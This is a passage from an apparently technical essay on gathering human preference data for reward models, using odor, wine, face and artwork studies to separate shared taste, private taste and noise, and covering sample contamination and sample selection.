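If raters can report no preference on both occasions, a developer can estimate $\tau$ and $\alpha$ from the same answers. Saravanan and colleagues show that, with answers scored +1, 0 and −1, the covariance between a rater's first and second answers equals $\tau$, and the share of zeros equals $\alpha$. The developer can also check whether the same people report no preference each time.

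In practice, people choose the "no preference" option much less often than the model assumes. In *Biases in paired preference tests* (Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues, 2019), 96 American and 192 Japanese participants received pairs of grapefruit juices, some of which contained the same juice twice. On the identical pairs, the Americans chose "no preference" 24% of the time and the Japanese 9%. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008), most consumers also reported a preference between identical potato chips, orange juices or cookies. Rating scales produced slightly fewer false preferences, and a scale with only six points produced the fewest.

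Some of these people may have felt they were expected to state a preference. Others may have enjoyed one sip more than another of the same juice, which would count as noise in the model. Identical pairs don't show which happened, but they show how people answer when the samples don't differ. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues) presents statistical tests that use such "placebo" pairs as the baseline for a real pair. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes also using them to identify and remove raters who avoid the no-preference option.

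A crude correction divides the share who choose "no preference" on the real pair by the share who choose it on pairs of identical items. If the shares are 12% and 24%, about half the raters had no preference. This assumes that people with a real preference never choose the option. That assumption can fail, because with the Japanese baseline of 9%, the same 12% would imply that about 133% of raters had no preference, which is impossible. The baseline should also come from the population the developer is studying.

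People without a preference may also not choose like a fair coin. Suppose blends A and B are equally popular among people who have a preference, but half the answers come from people who have none and pick the first sample 70% of the time. If A always comes first, it will receive 60% of the choices, so even the average will wrongly favour A. Randomising the order every time, including in the repeat, removes this bias on average. Hasegawa and colleagues found no clear bias towards the first sample in their test but still recommend balancing the order. Randomisation cannot remove a bias tied to the sample itself, such as a habit of picking the darker liquid when in doubt.

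### If raters remember their first answer

The repeat rule assumes that a rater's two answers are related only through the rater's lean. But someone who remembers choosing A may choose it again to be consistent. *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions* (Schwarz, Revilla and Weber, 2020) repeated a question at the end of a web survey, about 20 minutes and 127 questions after people had first answered it. When asked, 60% could reproduce their earlier answer, and the paper estimated the part due to memory at 17%.

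If a share $r$ of second answers merely repeat the first from memory, the observed rate of self-disagreement falls to $(1-r)D_{\text{same}}$, and the estimate of lasting disagreement rises by $2rD_{\text{same}}$. Suppose $r$ is 0.17 and every answer is otherwise random. Raters would appear to change their answers 41.5% of the time instead of 50%, and the rule would give a lasting disagreement of 0.17 where there is none. In the earlier example, the estimate would rise only from the true value of 0.6 to about 0.67. Memory therefore inflates the estimate most where answers are noisiest, because the rule then counts more of the noise as differences in taste.

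A survey question is easier to remember than one of thirty similar smells, so 17% is only an illustration. But a short distraction may not do much to make people forget their earlier answers. Schwarz and colleagues had some participants judge the grammar of sentences for a minute, but neither this nor a longer interval within the session reduced recall. They discuss a 1990 Dutch study by Van Meurs and Saris, which estimated that memory effects disappeared after 24 minutes if the questions in between were on similar topics and after 80 minutes if they were not. In another study they cite, health questionnaires gave similar test-retest results after two days and after two weeks.

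For smell, it seems sensible to wait at least two days before repeating a pair, put new codes on the vials and mix the repeats with other pairs of the same kind. A gap of days also prevents a cold or a bad mood from affecting both answers and being mistaken for a lasting taste. If the gap is too long, people's tastes may change, and the rule will count that real change as noise.

### Splitting the variance of ratings

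Ratings on a scale allow a similar separation. After subtracting each rater's average, so that a generous rater doesn't count as one with unusual tastes, a rating has three parts. Shared taste is how much people in general like the sample, private taste is how far this person's stable liking departs from that, and noise is whatever would change on another occasion. If these parts are independent and have variances $V_s$, $V_p$ and $V_e$, the expected correlations across samples are

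$$r_{\text{diff}}=\frac{V_s}{V_s+V_p+V_e}, \qquad r_{\text{same}}=\frac{V_s+V_p}{V_s+V_p+V_e}$$

Here $r_{\text{diff}}$ is the correlation between two raters' ratings, which reflects only the taste they share. The correlation between one rater's first and second ratings, $r_{\text{same}}$, also reflects that rater's private taste.

In an invented example, shared taste accounts for 0.3 of the variance in ratings, private taste for 0.3 and noise for 0.4. Two raters' scores would then correlate at 0.30, and one rater's repeated scores at 0.60. A developer with both correlations can subtract the first from the second to get the share for private taste, and subtract the second from 1 to get the share for noise. Without repeated ratings, the developer would know only that private taste and noise add up to 0.7.

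Now suppose a model predicts the shared part perfectly. Shared taste makes up half the variance of each person's stable liking, so the model's correlation with that liking is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_s}{V_s+V_p}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.3}{0.6}}\approx 0.71$$

More data on the average rater cannot raise this figure. Only information about the individual can.

The amount of private taste in real judgments varies widely. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, ratings of dominance correlated at 0.37 between raters and 0.62 within a rater. The difference, about 0.25, estimates private taste. For ratings of gender, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.87, a difference of only 0.08.

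A panel's mean rating can be steady even when its members' tastes differ. Honekopp (2006), in *Once more*, argues that experts on facial attractiveness missed this because they misread Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how reliable a combined score is. With the invented shares, the mean of 30 raters would have a reliability of 0.93, even though private taste accounts for as much of the variation in ratings as shared taste. Averaging removes both noise and private taste, but private taste still affects what each customer likes.

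The shares also depend on the items and on the form of the question. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that more diverse faces increased the shared part, and so did asking for yes-or-no answers instead of ratings on a scale with several points. A perfumer who measures shared taste using smells that range from jasmine to rotten fish will probably overestimate how much people's tastes agree on twenty jasmine blends.

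### How many repeats to collect, and on what

Estimating lasting disagreement separately for every pair takes too many answers. Saravanan and colleagues give sample sizes that guarantee a correct classification of a pair with 95% probability. If $\tau$ and $\alpha$ each lie 0.2 from the thresholds, one pair needs about 3,800 repeats by the same raters, 15,300 single forced choices and 240 answers with a "no preference" option. These sizes cover the worst case, so fewer answers would often be enough. But even with 64 repeats on a pair, the standard error of $\tau$ can be about 0.125, which is too large to tell a $\tau$ of 0.1 from one of 0.2.

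Pooling similar pairs is more practical if the developer wants to know about a kind of comparison rather than one particular pair. If 20 raters each judge 15 pairs twice, the 300 repeats give a 95% margin of error of at most about ±0.11 on the average $\tau$. With 60 raters and 30 pairs, the 1,800 repeats reduce it to about ±0.05. These figures cover only the error from the repeats and treat them as independent. The true margins are wider because each person supplies many answers. To account for this, the developer can randomly resample the raters many times, keeping each person's answers together, and see how much the average varies.

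The pairs should be a random sample of the comparisons the reward model will have to make, plus a few pairs of identical samples as a baseline. A developer may want extra repeats on pairs with nearly even splits, where lasting disagreement can be largest. Both rates should then come from new answers, because some pairs look evenly split only by luck, and reusing the answers used to select them would exaggerate the disagreement between raters. The same plan works for ratings, with single samples in place of pairs.

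### Averaging, personalising or asking again

Saravanan and colleagues turn the two estimates into a rule. If absent preference exceeds a chosen threshold, the rule is to ask again. If it doesn't, but lasting disagreement exceeds its own threshold, the rule is to predict for individuals or groups separately. If both are low, the rule is to average across people. They check absent preference first because it is risky to interpret choices that people may not have meant.

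They tested the rule only on 360 simulated pairs, a third for each action, with both thresholds at 0.15. With both repeats and the "no preference" option, the rule reliably recovered all three actions, but with either one alone it confused two of them. The simulated raters answered independently and flipped fair coins, so the test confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real people behave this way. The thresholds are also a choice, and a developer for whom a second perfume is expensive should require more lasting disagreement before making one.

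When asking raters again, the developer can start with a triangle test. If raters cannot tell the samples apart, the developer can record a tie. If they can, the question may be too vague, or they may find the samples hard to compare, perhaps because one perfume suits the office and the other an evening out. Offering "equally good" and "cannot compare" as separate options would distinguish two answers that a single "no preference" box combines.

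Before personalising, the developer should rule out that raters disagree because they are answering different questions, as with the sad piano piece. Such disagreement can also recur on every repeat, so the repeat rule cannot distinguish it from a difference in taste.

Even a real difference in taste may be hard to predict. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, trained models to infer a new person's preferences from a few of that person's judgments. With 20 face ratings, the correlation between the predictions and the person's other attractiveness ratings rose from 0.590 to 0.622. With 100 artwork ratings, the correlation rose from 0.432 to 0.554. For the pleasantness of odors, with 55 raters, there was no detectable gain. In the odor data, 68% of the variance remained after subtracting the averages for raters and molecules, and this remainder correlated at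 0.31 when people repeated their ratings. This suggests that a little under a third of it was lasting, so there was probably some individual taste to learn. The models may have failed to learn it because there were few raters and the chemical features were only weakly linked to liking.

Personalising matters most when people value opposite things. Higashi found no sign of this in the face data, where people differed in how much weight they gave each quality but not in which end of it they preferred. For artworks, the main dimension ran from abstract to figurative, and 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the population, so a reward model based on the average would favour the wrong end for them. But when 129 people, mostly students in Japan and China, rated some of the same artworks, the gain from personalising was only 0.028, compared with 0.123 in the original group. A developer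 therefore has to measure the gain among the intended users.

If averaging is the right choice, the budget should go to new raters rather than repeat ratings. With the invented shares, ten people who each rate a sample once give a mean with an error variance of 0.07. Five people who each rate it twice give 0.10, and one person who rates it ten times gives 0.34, because repetition never averages out that person's private taste. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* found the same pattern for 299 students in clinical settings, each assessed by three raters on two occasions. Adding raters made the average score much more reliable, while adding occasions with the same raters improved reliability only a little.

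## How much people agree about smell, taste and visual beauty

Researchers have often measured how much people agree about smells, wines, faces and pictures. They have less often asked the same person twice, which is necessary to tell lasting disagreement from noise.

### Odor pleasantness across cultures

Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022), in *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, tested the common belief that culture teaches people which smells to like. Fieldworkers asked 225 people in nine non-Western communities to line up ten pens, each containing a single odorant, from most to least pleasant. The communities included hunter-gatherers in Thailand, Malaysia and Mexico, farmers in the Andes, and city dwellers in Mexico and Thailand. Ranking suited people who did not use numerical scales. For comparison, the researchers converted earlier ratings by 55 New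 Yorkers into ranks.

The identity of the molecule explained 41% of the variance in pleasantness rankings, and culture explained 6%. Differences between individuals within a culture accounted for the other 54% (the shares are rounded). Each person ranked the molecules only once, so the 54% mixes private taste with noise. The 6% for culture may be too high, because the same calculation gave 2% after the researchers randomly shuffled people between cultures.

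Two people from the same culture ordered a pair of odors the same way about 66% of the time, and two people from different cultures about 64%, compared with 50% by chance. These percentages follow from average Kendall's tau values of 0.32 and 0.28. Tau is a rank correlation, equal to the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The cultures' average rankings agreed much more, with a mean correlation of 0.82.

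Arshamian and colleagues emphasise what people share in these results, while *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception despite individual differences* cites the same three percentages as evidence that smell is strikingly individual. A fragrance maker may not need a separate panel in every country to learn the average order of liking, but that average leaves out more than half of the variation, which matters when the aim is to please a particular customer.

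The 41% also depends on which ten odors were tested. The researchers chose them to run from unpleasant to pleasant, and their pleasantness varied more than in 99.8% of random sets of ten from the same collection. If a perfumer's candidates varied only half as widely in average pleasantness, the variance due to the molecule would be a quarter as large, because variance is proportional to the square of the spread. If people still differed from one another as much as before, the molecule's share of the total would fall from 41% to about 15%.

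People still agree about smells enough for a model to learn what they share. Arshamian and colleagues trained a model to predict New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other molecules from chemical structure alone. In every culture, the model's predicted ranking matched people's rankings better than the ranking of a randomly chosen member of the same culture did. This is a modest standard, because another person's ranking includes their own taste and noise, but the model met it even for communities far from New York.

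Rankings cannot show whether one culture likes all ten smells more than another does. In *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures*, Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues (2026) instead asked 394 people to rate 11 mostly food-related odors. The participants were Hadza in Tanzania, Dani in Papua, Pakistanis near Lahore and Scots in Stirling. The average order was again similar, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 between cultures, but the ratings themselves differed. Fish came last in all four cultures, but it averaged 14 out of 100 among the Pakistanis and 48.5 among the Hadza.

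The Hadza were split over the smell of fish. Their average rating was near neutral, but the standard deviation was 48, close to the maximum possible. They answered on a three-point scale, so these two figures imply that about 44% liked the smell, 47% disliked it and fewer than 10% were unsure. A reward model trained on the average would treat the smell as neutral, although hardly any Hadza felt that way. The other groups used a five-point scale, which may explain part of the contrast with them.

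Kowal and colleagues found that ratings varied about as much among children aged three to seven as among adults. They had expected people to disagree more as they grew up and absorbed their culture. Young children may answer less consistently than adults, so the comparison doesn't show that the children already had lasting tastes.

Culture may also affect other odor ratings more than it affects pleasantness. In *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception of 909 individuals* (Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues, 2025), people in 16 regions rated odors on 12 qualities. The researchers calculated a profile of how far each person's ratings departed, on average, from everyone else's. Region explained 9.6% of the variance in these profiles, while age and gender together explained 1.4%. Region mattered about twice as much for intensity (17%) as for pleasantness (8%). A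 habit of giving high numbers would also affect these profiles, so some of the regional difference may come from how people use rating scales rather than how they perceive smells.

### The same noses a week later

Bierling, Croy and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of laymen olfactory perception for 74 mono-molecular odors*, gathered descriptions and ratings from 1,227 people in Germany, most of whom smelled ten samples at home. A separate group of 60 rated six odors twice, about a week apart, and across them their first and second pleasantness ratings correlated at 0.81.

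Much of that consistency comes from obvious differences between the odors, because the researchers had picked four of the six for being extreme, including the most and least pleasant at that point. Taking one odor at a time leaves only variation between people, and the correlations then ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, averaging about 0.68. Roughly two-thirds of the variation in how much people liked a given odor therefore lasted at least a week.

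This figure probably overstates lasting taste, because it counts a general habit of giving high ratings as taste and because some participants may have remembered their answers. The corresponding figure in Higashi's odor data, which excludes each rater's average, was only 0.31. Arshamian and colleagues attributed 54% of the variance in odor pleasantness to individuals. Multiplying that share by each of the two figures would put private taste between 17% and 37% of the variance, with noise making up the rest of the 54%. This estimate is rough because it combines different people, odors and scales, but neither taste nor noise looks small enough to ignore.

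Agreement between two panels depends heavily on which quality they rate. Bierling and colleagues took the 56 odors that both they and Keller and Vosshall had tested, and compared their average ratings with those in the Keller dataset, which comes from *Olfactory perception of chemically diverse molecules* (2016). The averages correlated at 0.68 for pleasantness, 0.28 for intensity and −0.07 for warmth. Bierling and colleagues had diluted their samples to make them about equally strong, which left little difference in intensity to agree on, so the low correlation for intensity doesn't show that people cannot judge strength.

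People's descriptions of smells also differ because they use words differently. Keller and Vosshall gave 55 people 1,000 samples and 20 descriptors. One participant applied descriptors 508 times and another 9,678 times. Three people never used "fish", while one applied it to 505 samples. Anyone who treats these answers as reports of smell alone will mistake differences in how people use words for differences in what they perceive.

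Keller and Vosshall also found that people rated unfamiliar odors as neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and that about 70% of the samples participants could smell were unfamiliar to them. People may have given neutral ratings because they had no preference about these odors.

### Genes as a cause of lasting disagreement

Androstenone, a steroid found in human sweat and in the meat of male pigs, smells of urine to some people and of flowers or vanilla to others, and some cannot smell it at all. Keller, Zhuang and colleagues (2007), in *Genetic variation in a human odorant receptor alters odour perception*, traced part of the difference to one gene. They screened 337 human odor receptors in cultured cells and found one, OR7D4, that responded strongly to androstenone. A common variant of its gene produces a receptor that barely works.

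The researchers then sequenced the gene in 412 New Yorkers who had rated 66 odors. The 100 people with one working and one impaired copy rated androstenone as weaker and less unpleasant than the 255 with two copies of the common working form did. They were also less likely to call it "sickening" and more likely to say it smelled of vanilla. The two groups' intensity ratings differed significantly only for androstenone and a closely related steroid.

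The impaired variant is lifelong, so it should produce disagreements that recur when people are asked again. But it does not determine what a person will smell. Keller and colleagues found people with two impaired copies who could detect androstenone and people with two working copies who could not. *From musk to body odor* confirmed the link in new participants and found that the variant explained 2.5% of the variance in how strong they ranked the smell. A fragrance maker would therefore learn much less about a customer from a genetic test than from asking the customer to sniff a sample.

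Differences in receptors other than OR7D4 also affect how people perceive odors. Trimmer and colleagues (2019) sequenced the odor receptors of 332 people who had judged 68 odorants in *Genetic variation across the human olfactory receptor repertoire alters odor perception*. They often linked the perception of an odorant to a single receptor, and confirmed ten cases with laboratory tests of the receptor. *What Does the Human Olfactory System Do* lists other examples, including a receptor for beta-ionone, a violet-scented ingredient of many perfumes. People with a faulty version of this receptor need a higher concentration to notice the scent.

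When a perfumer adds beta-ionone to a blend, some customers will therefore notice more violet and others very little, so their ratings may differ even if they would all like violet equally. A reward model would not learn about this split from more samples of other ingredients, because the split appears only when raters smell beta-ionone.

Receptor genes also affect how people perceive food. In *Genetic Variation of an Odorant Receptor OR7D4 and Sensory Perception*, Lunde, Egelandsdal and colleagues (2012) studied cooked pork with natural levels of androstenone and confirmed that people with two working copies of the OR7D4 gene were more sensitive to the compound. Other genes alter how bitter certain substances taste.

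Some people cannot smell particular compounds for genetic reasons, and it is hard to say how many. *Olfactory training in specific anosmia to androstenone* reports estimates that 1.8% to 75% of people cannot smell androstenone, depending on the test and the definition. A developer should measure the share among the intended raters, at the concentration the product will contain.

### Wine judges who taste the same wine again

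*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested whether expert judges score the same wine consistently. At the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008, organisers hid three glasses from the same bottle among flights of 30 wines. Only about 10% of the judges kept all their scores for the repeated wine within one medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine a bronze and a gold. Judges scored wines they disliked more consistently than wines they liked.

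Hodgson then compared different raters in *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (2009). Of 2,440 wines that had entered more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those winners also received no award at another competition. Winning gold at one competition barely changed a wine's chance of winning gold at another. Luck alone can produce many gold medal winners. If every competition gave gold to a random 10% of its entries, a wine that entered five would have a 41% chance of winning at least one gold.

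The unrelated medals could come from random scoring or from panels with different but stable tastes. The results from the repeated glasses make random scoring the more likely explanation. But a long flight is a harsh test, because the palate tires and each wine changes the impression of the next. The same judges might be more consistent with three wines over dinner.

Later work suggests that wine judges are more reliable than earlier results implied, but still not very reliable. Cao and Stokes (2010) separated a judge's general severity from the ability to tell wines apart and from random variation, because a harsh judge may still rank wines consistently. *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012) reviewed earlier studies and found an average correlation of about 0.50 between a judge's repeated scores and about 0.34 between different judges' scores. By the formulas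 for splitting the variance of ratings, shared taste would then account for about a third of the variance, private taste for about a sixth and noise for half.

Averaging reduces this kind of noise. Gawel and Godden (2008) studied 571 experienced tasters in Australia and found that individuals differed greatly in consistency, but that the combined scores of small teams were more reliable. One wine judge is therefore a poor source of labels for a reward model, but a panel is usable.

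### Faces, landscapes, artworks and web pages

Honekopp had people rate faces more than once. In three experiments with different faces and raters, private taste influenced judgments of attractiveness about as much as shared taste did.

Germine and colleagues (2015) studied where private taste in faces comes from by asking 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex fraternal twins to rate faces. If genes shaped individual preferences, identical twins' ratings should have been much more alike than fraternal twins' ratings. The researchers concluded that the differences in taste came mostly from experiences unique to each person. A lasting disagreement can therefore have little to do with genes. The receptor studies don't show that most private taste in smell is genetic either.

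Agreement also varies with the kind of image. Vessel and colleagues found that raters agreed more about faces and landscapes than about buildings and artworks (*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts of human culture*, 2018). In Higashi's data, too, the population's average taste predicted a new person's ratings of faces better than their ratings of artworks. This may be because people learn about art and architecture in very different ways, while almost everyone has long experience of faces.

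Professional designers did not agree closely when they rated web pages. In *AUV-BENCH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), three designers rated each of 1,395 pages from 1 to 5 on eight aspects. All the designers had at least three years' experience and had studied 40 example pages that illustrated the scale, but Krippendorff's alpha between designers averaged only 0.368. It ranged from 0.328 for colour to 0.431 for layout.

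Alpha was 0.334 for the quality of the text and 0.402 for the match between pictures and text, within the range for the more visual aspects, although one might expect more agreement about whether text is clear or pictures match their captions. The researchers had removed seven designers who gave every page the same extreme score, so that kind of careless answer can't explain the low agreement. No designer rated a page twice, so it is unclear whether the remaining disagreement is noise or taste.

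The average of three designers' ratings had a reliability of 0.596 for colour and 0.694 for layout. By the usual formula for predicting reliability from the number of raters, a developer would need about nine designers per page for colour and six for layout to reach 0.8.

Zhao and colleagues found more agreement among specialists in Chinese painting, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.62 between two experts. The paintings may have differed more in quality than the web pages did, or the specialists may have shared a more settled tradition. We cannot tell from these two studies which explanation is right.

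### Noise, taste and the choice of items

The available figures use different statistics, so only large contrasts between them mean much:

| Judgment | Different raters | Same rater repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness of ten odors, people in ten populations | tau of 0.28 to 0.32 | no figure |
| Pleasantness of a single odor, German lay raters | no figure | correlation of 0.51 to 0.74 |
| Wine quality, experienced judges | correlation of about 0.34 | correlation of about 0.50 |
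| Chinese paintings, specialists | rank correlation of about 0.62 | no figure |
| Web pages, designers | alpha of 0.33 to 0.43 | no figure |

Disagreement about wine seems to be mostly noise. Judges match their own earlier scores only somewhat better than they match one another's, so these scores contain little stable private taste for a model to learn. Much of the disagreement about faces, however, recurs when the same people rate them again. Smell appears to lie in between, although this depends on whether one uses the German retest or Higashi's lower figure.

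Agreement between raters also depends on how varied the items are, as with the ten odors that Arshamian and colleagues chose. A published agreement figure is therefore unreliable for a reward model that will rank a less varied set of items.

Taste is partly shared and partly personal. Two strangers from different cultures order a pair of odors the same way 64% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if taste were purely subjective. A model that had learned from New Yorkers also predicted the rankings of Andean farmers. But the same people keep disagreeing about the same faces, and a receptor gene changes how unpleasant a steroid smells, so the differences can't all be errors in perceiving a single correct ranking.

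Experts don't reliably agree either. When designers rated web pages with a shared rubric, their agreement (alpha) was below 0.45 on every aspect, and wine judges often contradicted themselves within a single flight. The painting specialists did agree substantially, but none of these studies had experts and lay raters judge the same items, so we can't tell whether training made the experts agree more. A developer who plans to pay for experts could test this cheaply by having both groups rate the same thirty samples twice.

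## Choosing and checking samples from a space too large to cover

Thirty samples may be enough to compare two groups of raters, but a reward model has to score samples that nobody has rated. About 5,000 molecules have known odors, which is about 1% of the number of further candidates (500,000) that Lee and colleagues listed. They estimated that rating those candidates would take 70 person-years of "continuous smelling". That is about 74 minutes per molecule, enough for 15 people to smell it twice at about two and a half minutes each time. If "continuous" means day and night, the work would take about 300 person-years of ordinary working hours.

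A model must therefore extrapolate from a tiny fraction of the space. How well it extrapolates depends on which samples the developer chooses and whether the vials contain what the developer thinks they do.

### A trillion smells, or ten

The famous estimate in *Humans can Discriminate more than one Trillion Olfactory Stimuli* (Bushdid, Magnasco and colleagues, 2014) shows how badly extrapolation can go wrong. The researchers made mixtures of 10, 20 or 30 ingredients from a collection of 128 molecules. They gave 26 people 260 triangle tests, each comparing two mixtures that shared none, some or nearly all of their ingredients. In 148 of the tests, at least 14 people picked the odd vial out of three, which is significantly better than guessing. The researchers calculated that most people could tell apart two mixtures that shared less than about 51% of their ingredients.

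They then treated the number of distinguishable smells as a packing problem. There are $1.54 \times 10^{29}$ ways to choose 30 ingredients from 128. If two mixtures must differ in $d$ ingredients to smell different, the estimate is

$$z = \frac{\binom{128}{30}}{\sum_{x=0}^{d/2}\binom{30}{x}\binom{98}{x}}$$

The denominator counts the mixtures reachable from a given mixture by swapping up to $d/2$ ingredients. These similar mixtures form a ball, and the formula estimates how many such balls fit into the whole space. For mixtures of 30 ingredients, the estimate was 1.72 trillion, which Bushdid and colleagues presented as a lower limit.

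Gerkin and Castro, in *The number of olfactory stimuli that humans can discriminate is still unknown*, reanalysed the data and found that the answer depended on the size of the experiment. The value of $d$ came from counting significant results, and a larger experiment produces more significant results even if people's noses are no better. They recalculated the estimate for different numbers of people, assuming that any extra people would perform like the original ones:

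| People | Significance threshold | Estimated number of smells |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.025 | about 4,600 |
| 26 | 0.025 | 38 trillion |
| 135 | 0.025 | $1.54 \times 10^{29}$ (every possible mixture) |
| 26 | 0.001 | 35 million |

They also pointed out that the packing formula gives an upper limit, not a lower one.

Markus Meister, in *On the dimensionality of odor space*, challenged the assumption that every ball has its own smell. The tests show that neighbouring balls tend to smell different, but distant ones might smell the same. Similarly, you can paint tightly packed coins on a table with just three colours so that no two touching coins match, however many coins there are. When Meister applied the method to an imaginary microbe with only three responses to odors, it gave about 900 billion distinguishable smells. For a simulation of human colour vision built to distinguish a million colours,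 it gave more than $10^{27}$. He also showed that a model with only ten distinguishable smells, arranged in a circle, fitted the human data well, so the experiment was compatible with any number from ten to a trillion.

Both critiques contain checks that a reward-model developer can use, though neither shows that the true number is small. One check is to fit the model to a quarter, a half and all of the data and see whether the conclusion stops changing. Another is to run the whole procedure on simulated raters whose tastes are known. Gerkin and Castro also noted that each mixture appeared in only one pair, so the data could not place the mixtures on a common map. Similarly, if no blend appears in more than one pair, pairwise preferences alone cannot show how the blends in one pair rank against those in another.

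The number of samples a developer needs also depends on how many independent dimensions smell has. Trying every combination of five levels per dimension would take 15,625 samples with six dimensions and about 95 trillion with twenty. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* cites analyses suggesting that people's descriptions of odors vary along roughly six dimensions. Meister suggests that perception may have about twenty dimensions or fewer. Even six dimensions would help developers only if they could predict where a new molecule lies along them before anyone smells it.

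### The Principal Odor Map

Lee and colleagues tried to make that prediction from chemical structure with the Principal Odor Map. Earlier models usually received a "fingerprint", a list of the fragments in a molecule, with each fragment given equal weight. Lee and colleagues used a graph neural network, which treats atoms as points and bonds as the links between them. It starts with basic facts about each atom, such as its element, charge and number of attached hydrogens. It then repeatedly updates each atom's description using those of its neighbours, so the description comes to reflect the surrounding part of the molecule.

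The network combines the atoms' descriptions into 256 numbers, which are the molecule's coordinates on the map. A final layer uses them to predict which of 138 odor descriptors apply. Training adjusts the whole network to predict descriptors, so molecules with similar smells tend to receive similar coordinates even when their structures differ. Once the coordinates are weighted for the task, distance on the map can measure similarity.

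Lee and colleagues trained the network on the Goodscents and Leffingwell catalogues and held back 20% of the molecules for testing. For a typical descriptor, the best version had about an 89% chance of ranking a molecule with that descriptor above one without it.

Success on molecules from the same catalogues as the training data is weak evidence that a model will work elsewhere, because a model can learn patterns specific to one source. Lee and colleagues therefore tested their model on 400 new molecules. They chose molecules that differed in structure from one another, covered as many descriptors as possible, and differed from every training example in structure or smell. In the trained panel described earlier, at least 15 people each rated every molecule twice on 55 descriptors, which makes at least 660,000 ratings, counting descriptors left blank.

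The researchers dropped 77 molecules, 42 of them because they smelled too weak and 32 because of known or suspected contamination. Without retraining the model, they compared its predictions for the other 323 with the panel mean. The model came closer to the panel mean than the median panelist did for 53% of the molecules. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, did so for 41% after training on the same data with molecular fingerprints.

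Beating a single panelist is a modest standard, so the comparison between the two models is more informative. Because both learned from the same labels, the 12-percentage-point difference reflects how each represented and learned from the structures.

The model did best on descriptors with a simple chemical cause. Garlic smells usually come from molecules containing sulfur, and fishy ones from amines, a group of nitrogen compounds. It did worst on musk, which comes from at least five families of molecules and was the only descriptor on which the model fell outside the range of the human panelists. The model generally did well on descriptors with many training examples, such as fruity and floral, but its results on those with few ranged from good (fishy, cooling) to bad (ozone, fermented). A developer should therefore vary the number of samples by descriptor, since a few amines may be enough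 to teach a model what smells fishy, while musk needs examples from every family.

Lee and colleagues also built 41 triplets to test the model where structure is misleading. Each triplet had a known molecule and two new ones, one similar to it in structure and one different. The panel's descriptions showed that the structurally different one smelled more like the known molecule. Panelists confirmed this for 90% of the triplets when they rated the similarity directly. The model picked the right molecule in 50% of the triplets and the random forest in 19%.

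The graph network got about half the triplets right, no more than a coin flip would. This is still an improvement over the random forest, which got most of them wrong, because judging by structural similarity gives the wrong answer on every triplet. But the graph network remains unreliable where a small chemical change alters the smell, so a fragrance maker who wants to replace one molecule with a close relative should still have people smell both.

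### What was in the vials

The panelists sometimes smelled a different substance from the one the model received. They described 4,5-dimethyl-1,3-thiazol-2-amine as buttery, sweet and dairy, but the buttery smell came from traces of another compound, diacetyl.

Lee and colleagues found this by separating 50 of the samples into their components. A person sniffed each component as it emerged, and an instrument identified it. The results were:

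| Source of the sample's odor | Samples |
|---|---|
| The named compound alone | 11 |
| The named compound, with a minor contribution from contaminants | 15 |
| The named compound, with a major contribution from contaminants | 5 |
| Contaminants | 15 |
| Unclear | 4 |

The 50 samples were not typical. The researchers had picked many of them because the panelists disagreed with one another or with the model, and fishy, garlic and sulfurous smells were overrepresented. They estimated that 31.5% of all their stimuli had significant odorous contamination (95% confidence interval 27.4% to 35.6%). That would be about 126 of the 400 molecules. They removed only 32 for contamination, so many contaminated samples probably remained in the final test.

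An impurity can dominate the smell of a sample that is chemically very pure, because some substances smell far more strongly than others. Suppose a sample is 99.9% pure, but people can detect the impurity at a concentration 10,000 times lower than the main compound. Relative to its detection threshold, the impurity is then about 10 times as concentrated as the main compound.

Contamination did not consistently help or harm the model's measured accuracy. Lee and colleagues judged that removing it would improve the score for 6 of the 50 samples, worsen it for 6 and make no difference for 21, with the effect unclear for the other 17. Both the panel and the model described one sample, isobornyl methacrylate, as piney and floral, but the pine smell came from borneol, a related compound in the vial. The model may have matched the panel because similar impurities affected its training labels, which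 also described real samples.

The remedy depends on what the model is for. If a company will buy the same grade from the same supplier for its perfume, the panel's rating is right for the product, but the chemical formula given to the model is wrong. If the company plans to purify the ingredient or change supplier, the rating is misleading. Either way, the developer should record the supplier, batch and dilution of every sample. If testing every vial costs too much, the developer can test a random few and any with a surprising smell, such as a fishy note in a molecule without nitrogen.

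The same problem occurs with food and images. A panel comparing two jam recipes may be comparing a ripe batch of strawberries with an unripe one. Making each recipe twice, from different batches of fruit, would help reveal this. People may mark a photograph down for a watermark or heavy compression. A model trained on a clean copy will learn to associate the low score with the subject or composition, so the raters and the model should receive the same file.

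### Choosing the next sample

Suppose a fragrance maker can afford to have its panel rate 100 more molecules. A random selection would probably include many near-duplicates and few exceptional smells. The company can use its current model to choose a more useful set.

One method is to spread the samples out. At each step, the developer picks the candidate $x$ that is farthest from its nearest neighbour in the set $S$ of samples already rated:

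$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_x \min_{s \in S} D(x,s)$$

If three candidates lie 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 from their nearest rated neighbours, the developer picks the one at 0.9. This method tends to pick unusual candidates, so the developer should first remove any that are unsafe, unavailable or odorless.

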